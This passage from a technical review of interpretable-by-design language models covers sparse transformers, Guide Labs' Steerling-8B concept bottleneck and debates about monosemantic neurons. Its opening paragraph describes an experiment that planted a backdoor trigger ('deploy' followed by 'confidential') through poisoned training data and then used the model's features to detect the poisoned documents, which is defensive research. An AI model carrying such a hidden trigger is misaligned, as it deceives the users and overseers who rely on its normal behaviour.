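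They also tested whether the features could help find bad training data. They trained the small model to write "confidential" after "deploy", then used its features to search for 100 of those training documents among 12,800 clean ones. Its features did about as well as SAE features, though precision was low for both. The paper gives the share of poisoned documents as about 0.078 per cent, but 100 out of 12,900 is about 0.78 per cent, so the results are closer to chance than the paper's figure suggests.

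As with other built-in designs, the main advantage is that the features are part of the model's own computation. But attention still reads the dense residual stream directly, and the stream carries information past every bottleneck. When Mack and colleagues put the bottleneck before attention, the loss was similar but the features seemed harder to interpret.

### Thirty-five small sparse models

The Sparse Transformer limits the number of active neurons inside the MLP instead of restricting what the MLP can read. It computes every neuron and keeps the K largest activations:

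MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Korznikov and colleagues used models with five layers, a residual stream of 256 entries and 256 × M neurons in each MLP. They trained 35 models, one for every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five activity limits (K of 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

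For most of their tests they chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8. They compared its neurons with those of three ordinary models:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Ordinary, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Ordinary, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

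The sparse model scores higher than the ordinary model with equal loss, whose MLPs are an eighth as wide. The gap is about a quarter smaller when the ordinary model is equally wide, which leaves about three-quarters attributable to sparsity. The ordinary models' scores also rise with width, which fits the idea that neurons become polysemantic when there are too few of them, although the intervals overlap.

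The researchers found a recognisable meaning for each of 20 randomly chosen neurons, such as loud noises, throwing, or the moral at the end of a story. Weak activations fit these meanings less well. For example, one neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its maximum strength, it also fires on the word "It" in a passage about a boy who regrets throwing a telephone away. Keeping only the eight largest activations on each token does not remove all such cases, because a weak activation can still be among those eight.

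The circuits are small even though the researchers did not make any weights sparse. In tests on 16 sentences, a median of 12 neurons was enough to keep 95 per cent of the expected word's probability. At most 40 neurons can be active on a token, or about 400 over a ten-token sentence. But predicting "door" took 49 neurons, and no circuit of up to 50 was enough for "paper". The circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention moves information between words.

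The sparse MLP's true units are known, so it can also be used to test post-hoc methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of units and sparsity. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output with an error of less than 4 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a true output direction and its closest match was 0.46. For the transcoder, it was 0.71. As in the tests on artificial data, the SAE reconstructed activations well without finding the units that produced them.

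### Trading width for sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues summarised the losses of their models with a formula:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Suppose a model of width M₁ has 64 active neurons, and another of width M₂ has 8. They have equal loss when

M₁^(−0.038) × 64^(−0.015) = M₂^(−0.038) × 8^(−0.015)

Rearranging gives

M₂ / M₁ = (64 / 8)^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.39 ≈ 2.3

Cutting the number of active neurons eightfold therefore requires about 2.3 times the width. Setting the two exponents to opposite ends of their 95 per cent intervals gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.0 times.

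This calculation compares two sparse models, so it doesn't show how many more neurons a sparse model needs than an ordinary one. The chosen sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model of equal loss. The formula gives a similar figure if all 1,024 neurons of the ordinary MLP are treated as active, since (1,024 / 8)^0.39 is about 7. On that assumption, the required expansion grows with the size of the ordinary model, and an MLP with 16,384 neurons would need about 20 times as many to work with only eight active. A larger model could allow more neurons to be active, but that might make them harder to interpret.

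The compute needed for the extra width depends mainly on the hardware. If the hardware multiplies every zero, the sparse model's layers need about 5.7 times as much arithmetic per token as those of the ordinary model with the same loss. (This counts the MLP and attention weights but not the token embeddings.) If the hardware could skip every inactive neuron, the total would fall to about 1.2 times the ordinary model's. The sparse model would still have to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, but the other steps of training, including the updates to the MLP weights, would involve only those eight. Much of the Sparse Transformer's extra compute might therefore be avoidable, whereas the ParityTransformer would need more text on any hardware.

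### Compressing the sparse layer

To see how neurons become polysemantic, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse MLP in the third layer. The smaller MLP learned only from the larger one's inputs and outputs, and reproduced the outputs with an error of about 8 per cent.

They then measured which neurons in the two MLPs were active together. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activity of every dense neuron on the tokens where the sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of that activity. Conversely, 80 per cent of a dense neuron's activity was linked to about 150 sparse neurons. The two numbers are consistent, since there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones and 20 × 8 is 160.

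The figure of 150 probably overstates how many separate meanings a dense neuron has. Eight sparse neurons fire on every token, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them is also linked to the other seven. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons.

The weights give more direct evidence of mixing. For each dense neuron, the team averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, in proportion to the strength of each link. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. A dense neuron is thus partly a blend of the sparse neurons it replaces, but the blend accounts for only about 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the squared length of its weight vector.

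The experiment shows that a narrow MLP can approximate a wide sparse one by mixing its neurons, much as in the theory of superposition, but not that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons for this reason. The narrow MLP mixed sparse features because the researchers trained it to copy a sparse layer, while an ordinary language model learns directly from text.

### Can large sparse models match ordinary ones?

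Mixture-of-experts models often make their MLPs 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that highly sparse transformers "may not need to sacrifice language modelling performance". Their own experiments give only limited support for this at larger scales.

The formula's error can be more than half the size of the sparsity effect it predicts. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 per cent, or 0.045 nats. For the model with M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives a loss of about 1.441, but the actual loss was 1.466. The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation in loss across all the models, but most of that variation comes from width. Every model also used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the losses would vary between training runs.

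Extra width was also less useful at the widest setting. With M = 64 and K = 8, about 23 per cent of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5 per cent at M = 32, so doubling the nominal width multiplied the number of working neurons by only about 1.6. The team had reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. A better method might prevent dead neurons, as the adjusted scores did in the ParityTransformer, but these results don't support extending the formula to much wider layers.

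The formula also has no floor for the irreducible loss, so it can't hold for arbitrarily wide MLPs. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), the similar law for SAEs also had no floor at first, and its developers added one after testing a wider range of dictionary sizes. The SAE law also includes an interaction, in which extra width helps more when more latents are active. If the same were true of Sparse Transformers, widening the MLP would help least in the sparsest models.

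The largest uncertainty is whether children's stories require enough features to test the idea. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn mostly simple syntax, characters' states and story conventions, not world knowledge or abstract reasoning. They also did not vary the number of layers or the width of the residual stream. If general text requires many more features per neuron, the width needed to separate them could be much greater.

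Larger models can predict well with sparse activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, the mild penalty that barely affected performance left more than 99 per cent of MLP activations at zero. The paper focused on efficiency and did not test whether the neurons were easier to interpret. The Sparse Transformer's limit is stricter, at 99.9 per cent.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went further by making every expert a single neuron. To avoid scoring every neuron, the router scores two short lists and picks the best pairs, each of which identifies one neuron. Two lists of 1,000 entries therefore cover a million neurons. Each layer has several parallel channels with eight active neurons each, and in the largest models each token uses less than 0.1 per cent of the MLP parameters. In tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters, these models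 had lower perplexity than ordinary ones that used the same number of arithmetic operations. This is the strongest evidence that very sparse MLPs need not reduce capability for a given amount of arithmetic. But Schug did not compare training times, and current GPUs run these layers less efficiently than dense ones.

It is also unclear how readable such large models are. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug found that similar words, such as names or forms of "to be", activated similar groups of neurons. This doesn't establish that each individual neuron has one meaning.

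*The Expert Strikes Back* found that single neurons in existing mixture-of-experts models tracked known concepts better when the router selected a smaller share of the experts. A model with about 1 billion active parameters did better than an ordinary model with 7 billion. However, the test scored each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. It also used the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to produce a good match.

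The router itself can also mix features. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that training encourages a model to send unrelated subjects to the same expert if they rarely occur together, because they will seldom interfere. Each neuron inside the expert could then have a clear meaning while the decision to use that expert remained polysemantic.

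## 2026: a concept bottleneck at eight billion parameters

The weight-sparse models and the ParityTransformer constrain a model at many points, and both needed at least eight times the compute of an ordinary model. In 2026 the company Guide Labs reported a much smaller penalty for a design that adds a readable layer at a single point, just before the output. Its model, Steerling-8B, expresses its final internal state in terms of named concepts such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Guide Labs describes the loss of capability as a small offset that doesn't grow as models get larger. If so, very large models could have this kind of interpretability with almost no loss of capability, though it is more limited than what the sparse designs aim for.

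### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. Training one requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, with a separate loss for each. If the step from concept scores to the answer is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores. A person can then correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

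A score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem that Mahinpei and colleagues called leakage in 2021. For example, a score for "sports" might also encode a person's gender if the final step learned to treat 0.90 and 0.95 differently. The prediction would still follow exactly from the scores, but "sports" would not fully explain it. Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the final step on the true concept labels, so that it never learned to use such differences.

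Language models also need far more concepts than a typical classifier. CB-LLM, a 2025 concept bottleneck for language models, used concepts that ChatGPT proposed for particular tasks, such as judging reviews or sorting news articles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report, describes such lists as too narrow for a general model. In 2024, Aya Ismail, a Guide Labs co-founder, had worked on a partial solution that gave generative models an extra channel of unlabelled concepts for information missing from the list. Steerling-8B also uses this idea.

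### Rebuilding the final state

Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers. Its concept module sits after the last one and splits the final state h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a sum of learned directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is the part of h that the two sums leave out.

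The model then scores each possible token by multiplying h̄ by that token's weight vector, W_y. This score is called a logit, and because the step is linear, it splits into the same three parts:

logit = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1), the sum of a known part (2, 0), a discovered part (0.5, 1.5) and a residual (0.5, −0.5). For a token with weights (2, 1), the three parts contribute 4, 2.5 and 0.5 to the logit, which is 7. If the known part comes from a single concept, switching that concept off with the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 4.

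This split is exact for any set of concepts, because the residual is whatever the other two parts leave out of h. Subtracting a few random directions from an ordinary model's final state and treating the remainder as the residual would give an equally exact split. Guide Labs acknowledges that the split could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual carried most of the prediction. Training therefore has to move information into the concepts.

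### Labels and losses

The concept labels come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates to get its list of concepts. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text.

In a blind test, people saw words typical of a concept's passages and rated possible names for the concept. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The labels for individual passages are less reliable. A language-model judge gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant the concept was moderately present.

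Training combines four losses. The prediction loss is the usual one, calculated from h̄. The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it:

probability for the passage = 1 − Π(1 − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the concept's activation on token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give a probability of 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. The independence loss discourages the known and discovered parts from varying together.

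During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the discovered concepts, because Guide Labs blocks their training signals from reaching the rest of the model. The transformer layers, or backbone, must learn an additional labelling task, but no loss trains them to give features separate neurons. This could explain much of the difference in lost capability between this model and the sparse designs.

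Guide Labs also applies dropout to the residual, randomly removing some of it during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. The dropout rate was 10 per cent in pretraining and 30 per cent in a later stage.

To limit leakage, the model sometimes makes its predictions from the true labels instead of its own activations for the known concepts. The share of predictions made from true labels fell from 100 to 50 per cent during Steerling-8B's pretraining. When Guide Labs let this share fall to zero in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, capability stayed the same, but the score for how well the concepts' directions matched their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the concepts have kept their meanings.

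### Removing the residual

Guide Labs also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual, so that all information had to pass through the known and discovered concepts. Its loss stayed well above that of the model with a residual. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25 per cent, its accuracy was about 31 per cent instead of 36, so removing the residual eliminated almost half the model's advantage over guessing. This version is closer to a true bottleneck, but Guide Labs rejected it because it was less capable. The claim of a small offset applies only to the design with a residual.

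Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release announcement, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results can both be true, because dropout had prepared the finished model for a missing residual, and a model can often still choose the right answer from a short list when its predictions have become noticeably worse. Loss would be a more sensitive measure.

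The concept module gives each concept its own direction, which the technical report says "sidesteps superposition by construction". The directions still overlap, because the 33,732 known concepts share 4,096 dimensions. The discovered concepts overlap far more, because Guide Labs saves memory by storing their directions as the product of two narrow matrices. This confines them all to 256 dimensions, with almost 400 concepts per dimension. In a small model, removing this restriction raised the concepts' share of the logits from about 80 to 90 per cent.

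### Testing the fixed offset

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) first described interpretability as a "fixed tax". They trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module, and each pair had almost the same average benchmark scores throughout training. Their formula for the rebuilt state did not include a residual, but two of their interpretability measures did, so it is unclear how much information could bypass the concepts.

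The larger study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers both autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that works on blocks of 64 tokens. For both autoregressive and diffusion models, Guide Labs trained versions with and without the concept module at four compute budgets, using four to six model sizes per budget. It estimated the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a power law to the four results. It estimated the irreducible loss with a separate fit to all the runs.

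| Models | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In its announcement of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs says the models with concepts have "the same slope and a small constant gap". But the slopes in the table differ, and the intervals for the exponents don't overlap. The technical report claims a fixed shift in the exponents, which means the gap in loss can't be constant.

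The concept models' loss falls faster as compute increases. Taken literally, the autoregressive exponents imply that the concept module's compute multiplier shrinks by about 28 per cent with each tenfold increase in the ordinary model's compute, and the diffusion exponents imply about 46 per cent. If these trends continued, models with concepts would eventually overtake those without them, though Guide Labs does not claim this.

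Guide Labs attributes the steeper slopes to the size of its concept library, which is the same for every model. The smallest backbone has 9 million parameters, and the concept module adds 74 million. By the report's formula for training compute, a model of that size needs about 2.9 times as much compute per token with the module as without it. The module adds about 31 per cent to the compute for a 200-million-parameter backbone, 10 per cent for one with 1.5 billion, and 3 to 4 per cent for Steerling-8B.

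This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the gap in small models is a poor guide to the gap in large ones. The gap would shrink quickly while the module accounted for much of the total computation, then more slowly. The remaining gap would depend on how much the concept labels and residual dropout harm the backbone's predictions, which is hard to isolate in these results.

The range of compute is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's abstract. The ordinary models used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and the concept models from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these small runs. Guide Labs reports no comparable 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so the module's effect on capability at that size is unknown. Training one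 would have been expensive, since Steerling-8B's pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

The estimates of irreducible loss don't help. If they were accurate, adding the concept module would lower the best achievable loss by about 0.7 nats, which is hard to explain because the module with its residual returns the same final state it receives. The wide intervals suggest that the runs contain too little information to determine the irreducible loss.

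The diffusion results also depend on how researchers estimate the loss, because predictions are easier when fewer tokens are hidden. Four ways of averaging over the amount of hidden text gave exponents from −0.071 to −0.039 for the same ordinary diffusion models. That range is wider than the 0.019 difference between the models with and without concepts. Guide Labs used the same method for both, so the comparison is fair, but another method might give a different offset.

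### The forecast for Steerling-8B

As further support, Guide Labs used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. With the fitted exponent of 0.072, the difference of 0.11 nats is equivalent to

(2.72 / 2.61)^(1/0.072) ≈ 1.8

times the compute. Subtracting an irreducible loss would make the multiplier larger. The forecast is therefore too imprecise to rule out a cost of tens of per cent. The simple power law that produced the exponents in the table did much worse, predicting a loss of 2.25.

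The loss of capability depends on how an ordinary model would have performed, so even a more accurate forecast wouldn't measure it. Such a forecast would show only that the performance of concept models is predictable from smaller concept models. Some of the error may arise because Steerling-8B used a different mixture of text and a different schedule for hiding tokens than the small models did.

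### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Two of these test mathematics. The last column gives the average without them:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
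| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11 per cent below the other models' average of 57.8, close to the "approximately 10%" in the report. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, though it used about half their compute. Its lead over them comes entirely from mathematics, especially GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which it scored 44.4 per cent, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without the mathematics tests, Steerling-8B has the lowest average in the table.

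Much of the model's score reflects training decisions unrelated to concepts. Its GSM8K accuracy was 14.0 per cent until Guide Labs trained it on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen during the second half of pretraining, which Guide Labs attributes to hiding too many tokens. The extra training, with fewer hidden tokens, raised its MMLU score by about 17 points.

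LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling-8B in design, because it also generates text by filling in hidden tokens. It scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute, but its training data also differed. The other models' scores come from outside reports, whose test formats may not match. OLMo 2, for example, scored 79.8 per cent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, while the other five models scored between 45.9 and 53.2.

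The table therefore shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but it doesn't show how much capability the module removes. The model compared less favourably with others after it was trained to follow instructions. It then averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 at 27.9 but behind DeepSeek at 37.4 and three other models that averaged above 50.

### Four measures of interpretability

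Guide Labs reports that interpretability improved with compute on all four of its measures. Three of Steerling-8B's results were close to the forecasts from smaller models, and its independence loss was better than forecast:

| Measure | Better when | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concepts' share of the logits | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
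| Match between directions and names (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept loss looks tiny because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. Atlas assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage in a held-out sample. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs reports better evidence in its release announcement, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts. If AUC has its usual meaning, a passage with a concept would score higher for that concept than a passage without it about 96 per cent of the time.

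The concepts' share of a logit is

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

In the two-dimensional example, the share is 6.5/7, or 93 per cent. But the share can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the known concepts added 4 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtracted 4 and the residual added 1, the concepts' share would be 89 per cent, despite their having no net effect. A part that raised every token's logit by the same amount would also count towards the share, even though it wouldn't change the prediction. The share includes discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts with human labels.

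Independence loss measures only whether the known and discovered parts vary together. A model could score well even if two known concepts remained mixed or the backbone's neurons remained polysemantic. Guide Labs' conclusion that representations become "more disentangled" with scale therefore applies only to the separation between the known and discovered parts.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the known and discovered parts more independent, while more data mainly improved the match between directions and names. Size and data, treated separately, explained 62 to 94 per cent of the variation between runs, while compute alone explained 49 to 75 per cent.

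Steerling-8B's training did not follow this pattern closely. Its match score rose to nearly 4 in the first third of pretraining, then settled at 3.73 as the model trained on more data. Its independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining but rose sharply in the final third, when the model relied more on its own concept predictions and more tokens were hidden. The loss reached 2.86 after instruction tuning. Interpretability on these measures therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on scale. Ismail and colleagues had earlier used different measures and found that concept detection changed little as models grew.

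### Do the concepts explain the predictions?

A forum commenter on the *Steerling-8B* release argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The commenter calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals people use to understand it. The objection resembles Gwern's worry about covert computation in models with softmax linear units.

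In its defence, Guide Labs defines a faithful explanation by what happens when someone intervenes. The concepts lie on the path to the output, and the split can be used to predict correctly how changing one concept affects each logit if the other parts stay fixed. Guide Labs also cites the human ratings of the concept names and the concepts' large share of the logits. It limits its claim to these explanations of the output and does not say that every neuron or attention head is understandable.

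This answers the strongest version of the objection, since changing a known concept must change the logits unless its direction has no effect on them. But it doesn't show that the concept explains how the model reached its prediction. The module receives the final state only after 32 layers have processed the text. The model may activate a medical concept because it is about to write "aspirin", in which case the concept describes a prediction the backbone has already made.

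The residual ε weakens the explanation further. If the module had not detected the medical concept, ε would have been larger by exactly the missing amount, and the finished model would have produced the same logits. Editing the concept can therefore change the output even if detecting it was unnecessary for the original prediction.

Steering gives a more practical test. Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the backbone's hidden states in several layers, and a language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expresses the concept and for its quality:

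| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt gave a better combined score than steering. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength, so an exact split of the final logits was not enough to make the concepts reliable controls for the backbone. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having been steered during training. It added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering, using text with labels for individual tokens. Steering the improved model roughly matched the combined score for prompting the earlier one. In a smaller test, adding these phases left benchmark scores almost unchanged,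 so better steering did not require a clear loss of capability.

### An independent test in medical triage

Guide Labs, the company that reported these results, has a commercial interest in the approach because it markets a product called Clarity that runs on Steerling-8B. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the model on 400 medical cases. The model had to recognise which patients needed urgent help, and it detected 51 of the 144 hazards.

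The steering experiment used 132 hazardous cases written by a physician. The model had detected 47 of them and missed 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues found the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between other detected and missed hazards of the same type, then set those activations to various values. The best setting, which switched the concepts off completely, corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected before. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 detected ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

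Some of these changes may be due to chance. The original answers were randomly sampled, and Basu and colleagues mention switching to deterministic answers for only two of their other methods. If the model had answered every case again with the same 36 per cent chance of detecting a hazard, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. The results for random concepts are close to this. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the selected concepts controlled the decision, and it can't show precisely how much harm the edits did.

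The test was also difficult for Steerling-8B. The version Guide Labs had released in February was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues judged its answers by searching for keywords. They describe its concept library as medical, although Guide Labs classifies only 8 per cent of the concepts under medicine. The model may have lacked suitable concepts for some of the 18 types of hazard.

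For comparison, they steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, along the average difference between its internal states for detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 detections. The models and their training differ too much for a direct ranking, but the ordinary model, which has no built-in concepts, was easier to correct in this test.

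## Late 2026: the dispute over whether neurons are already separate

Most of the designs so far assume that ordinary neurons each mix several features. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and Barez and colleagues still presented this as the standard view in November 2026. During 2026, however, several groups re-examined neurons with better tools and found them much easier to understand than expected. If ordinary neurons mostly represent one feature each, capable models are already largely disentangled, and separating their features might reduce capability very little.

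### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents. Their main task was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked units by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones and froze the rest at their average activations. Their main score was

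faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_frozen) / (P_full − P_frozen)

Here P is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, measured for the circuit alone, the model with every unit frozen, and the full model. If these values are 4.5, 0 and 5, the circuit's faithfulness is 90 per cent. Arora and colleagues also removed each circuit from the full model to check that the preference for the right verb disappeared.

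A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. Equally faithful circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

Two choices in earlier work had made neurons look worse than SAE latents. Researchers had usually compared the latents with the entries of the MLP's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together, rather than with the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from a noisy method of estimating each unit's influence. The team replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around a single input.

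The connections between these neurons are much less sparse. The 1,000 most influential neurons could have up to 500,000 connections, and the team needed about 100,000 of them to keep just over 80 per cent of the effect. OpenAI's weight-sparse model used nine connections to close a string. The tasks and counting methods differ, but the neurons in an ordinary model clearly interact in far more ways.

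Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state. The selected neurons have the predicted effects, but the team chose them for their clear descriptions, so they provide little evidence about the other 234. A neuron in a small circuit may also have unrelated functions in other texts.

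### Rereading the original examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers misread the examples that first convinced them neurons were mixed. These examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. In one, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and Cammarata and Chris Olah took this as evidence of superposition.

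Cammarata now thinks both readings are mistaken. According to a Chinese press account of the essay (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*), the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and flames, and responds negatively to round shapes. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Researchers had misread them partly because they relied on synthetic images optimised to activate each neuron. The training photographs included many more dogs than cars, and the synthetic images drifted towards dogs. The superposition explanation also requires later neurons to recover the car by reading the supposed combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata found none that do.

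The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, which Cammarata attributes to an architecture whose deep layers learned poorly. Later architectural improvements, meant to help deep layers learn, also made 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. This is the most direct evidence that a change can make neurons clearer without reducing capability.

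Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. According to 高, Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one of them covered ten of the old curve detectors.

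This counts against the idea that a network short of neurons always packs unrelated features together, though the theory of superposition doesn't predict that it always will. In the toy models, features overlapped only when each was usually absent. Curves are common in photographs, so a layer that detects them may gain little from superposition. Language models are a harder test because they have to represent many very rare facts. The narrow layer may also have lost capability, because a neuron that covers ten kinds of curve can't distinguish between them on its own.

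### A smaller share, but a larger number

Cammarata and four colleagues tested the argument on a mixture-of-experts language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which they call a modest effect. With the illustrative exponent of 0.06, this increase corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.6. The model had not been trained with this limit, and training it that way might make the increase smaller.

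A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied this test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found how many neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
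|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed therefore grew by

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20 times

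If a model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, its average neuron matters on about one token in five, compared with more than one in three for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Neurons therefore become more selective as models grow, as Cammarata's argument would suggest. But a neuron with a meaning as narrow as "blue" would matter on far fewer than one token in five. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a small project on Gemma 2 2B, similarly found that neurons were active above a threshold on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens.

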